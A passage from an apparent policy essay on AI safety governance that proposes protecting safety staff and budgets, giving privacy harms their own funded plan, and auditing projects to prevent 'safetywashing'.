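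The best answer is to protect part of the budget and some of the staff from daily demands. The data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint, is a useful model. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss her for doing it, and she reports to the highest level of management. A head of safety with the same protection, and the power to stop a model's release, could resist a manager who wanted to move the staff to other work.

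People who speak for present victims may fear that talk of catastrophe will draw attention away from someone like a woman whose address has leaked. They have good reason, because the Singapore Consensus was supposed to set a broad agenda and yet barely covers privacy. A joint programme should therefore give privacy its own row in its plan, its own budget and a responsible person from the start. It should also publish how many complaints it receives and how long victims wait for an answer, since a mission statement that mentions "all harms" would be easy to ignore.

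Iluobe and Selvan also argue that near-term and structural risks are complementary, because weakness in one area can make the other worse. Widespread disinformation, for example, can weaken the democratic oversight needed to restrain a powerful AI company. This is a good reason to fund work on both, but it doesn't show how much each should get. A programme that justified all its privacy work by its effect on catastrophic risk would also soon neglect victims whose cases don't affect that risk.

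A broad programme could also let companies describe ordinary product work as safety. Training an assistant to follow instructions more accurately may prevent some accidents, but customers would pay for it anyway. Bengio and colleagues warn against *safetywashing*, or using safety to justify research that has no net safety benefit. They apply the warning to methods for supervising very intelligent systems, because companies could use these methods to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor.

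The register can make safetywashing harder. Anyone who wants money from the safety budget would have to name the row their project serves, state which measure it should change and by how much, and explain why the company would not do the work for commercial reasons. An outside auditor would check the result a year later. Some useful projects would fail this test, such as basic research whose benefits nobody can predict, so the programme should keep a small, separate fund for them and publish what it pays for.
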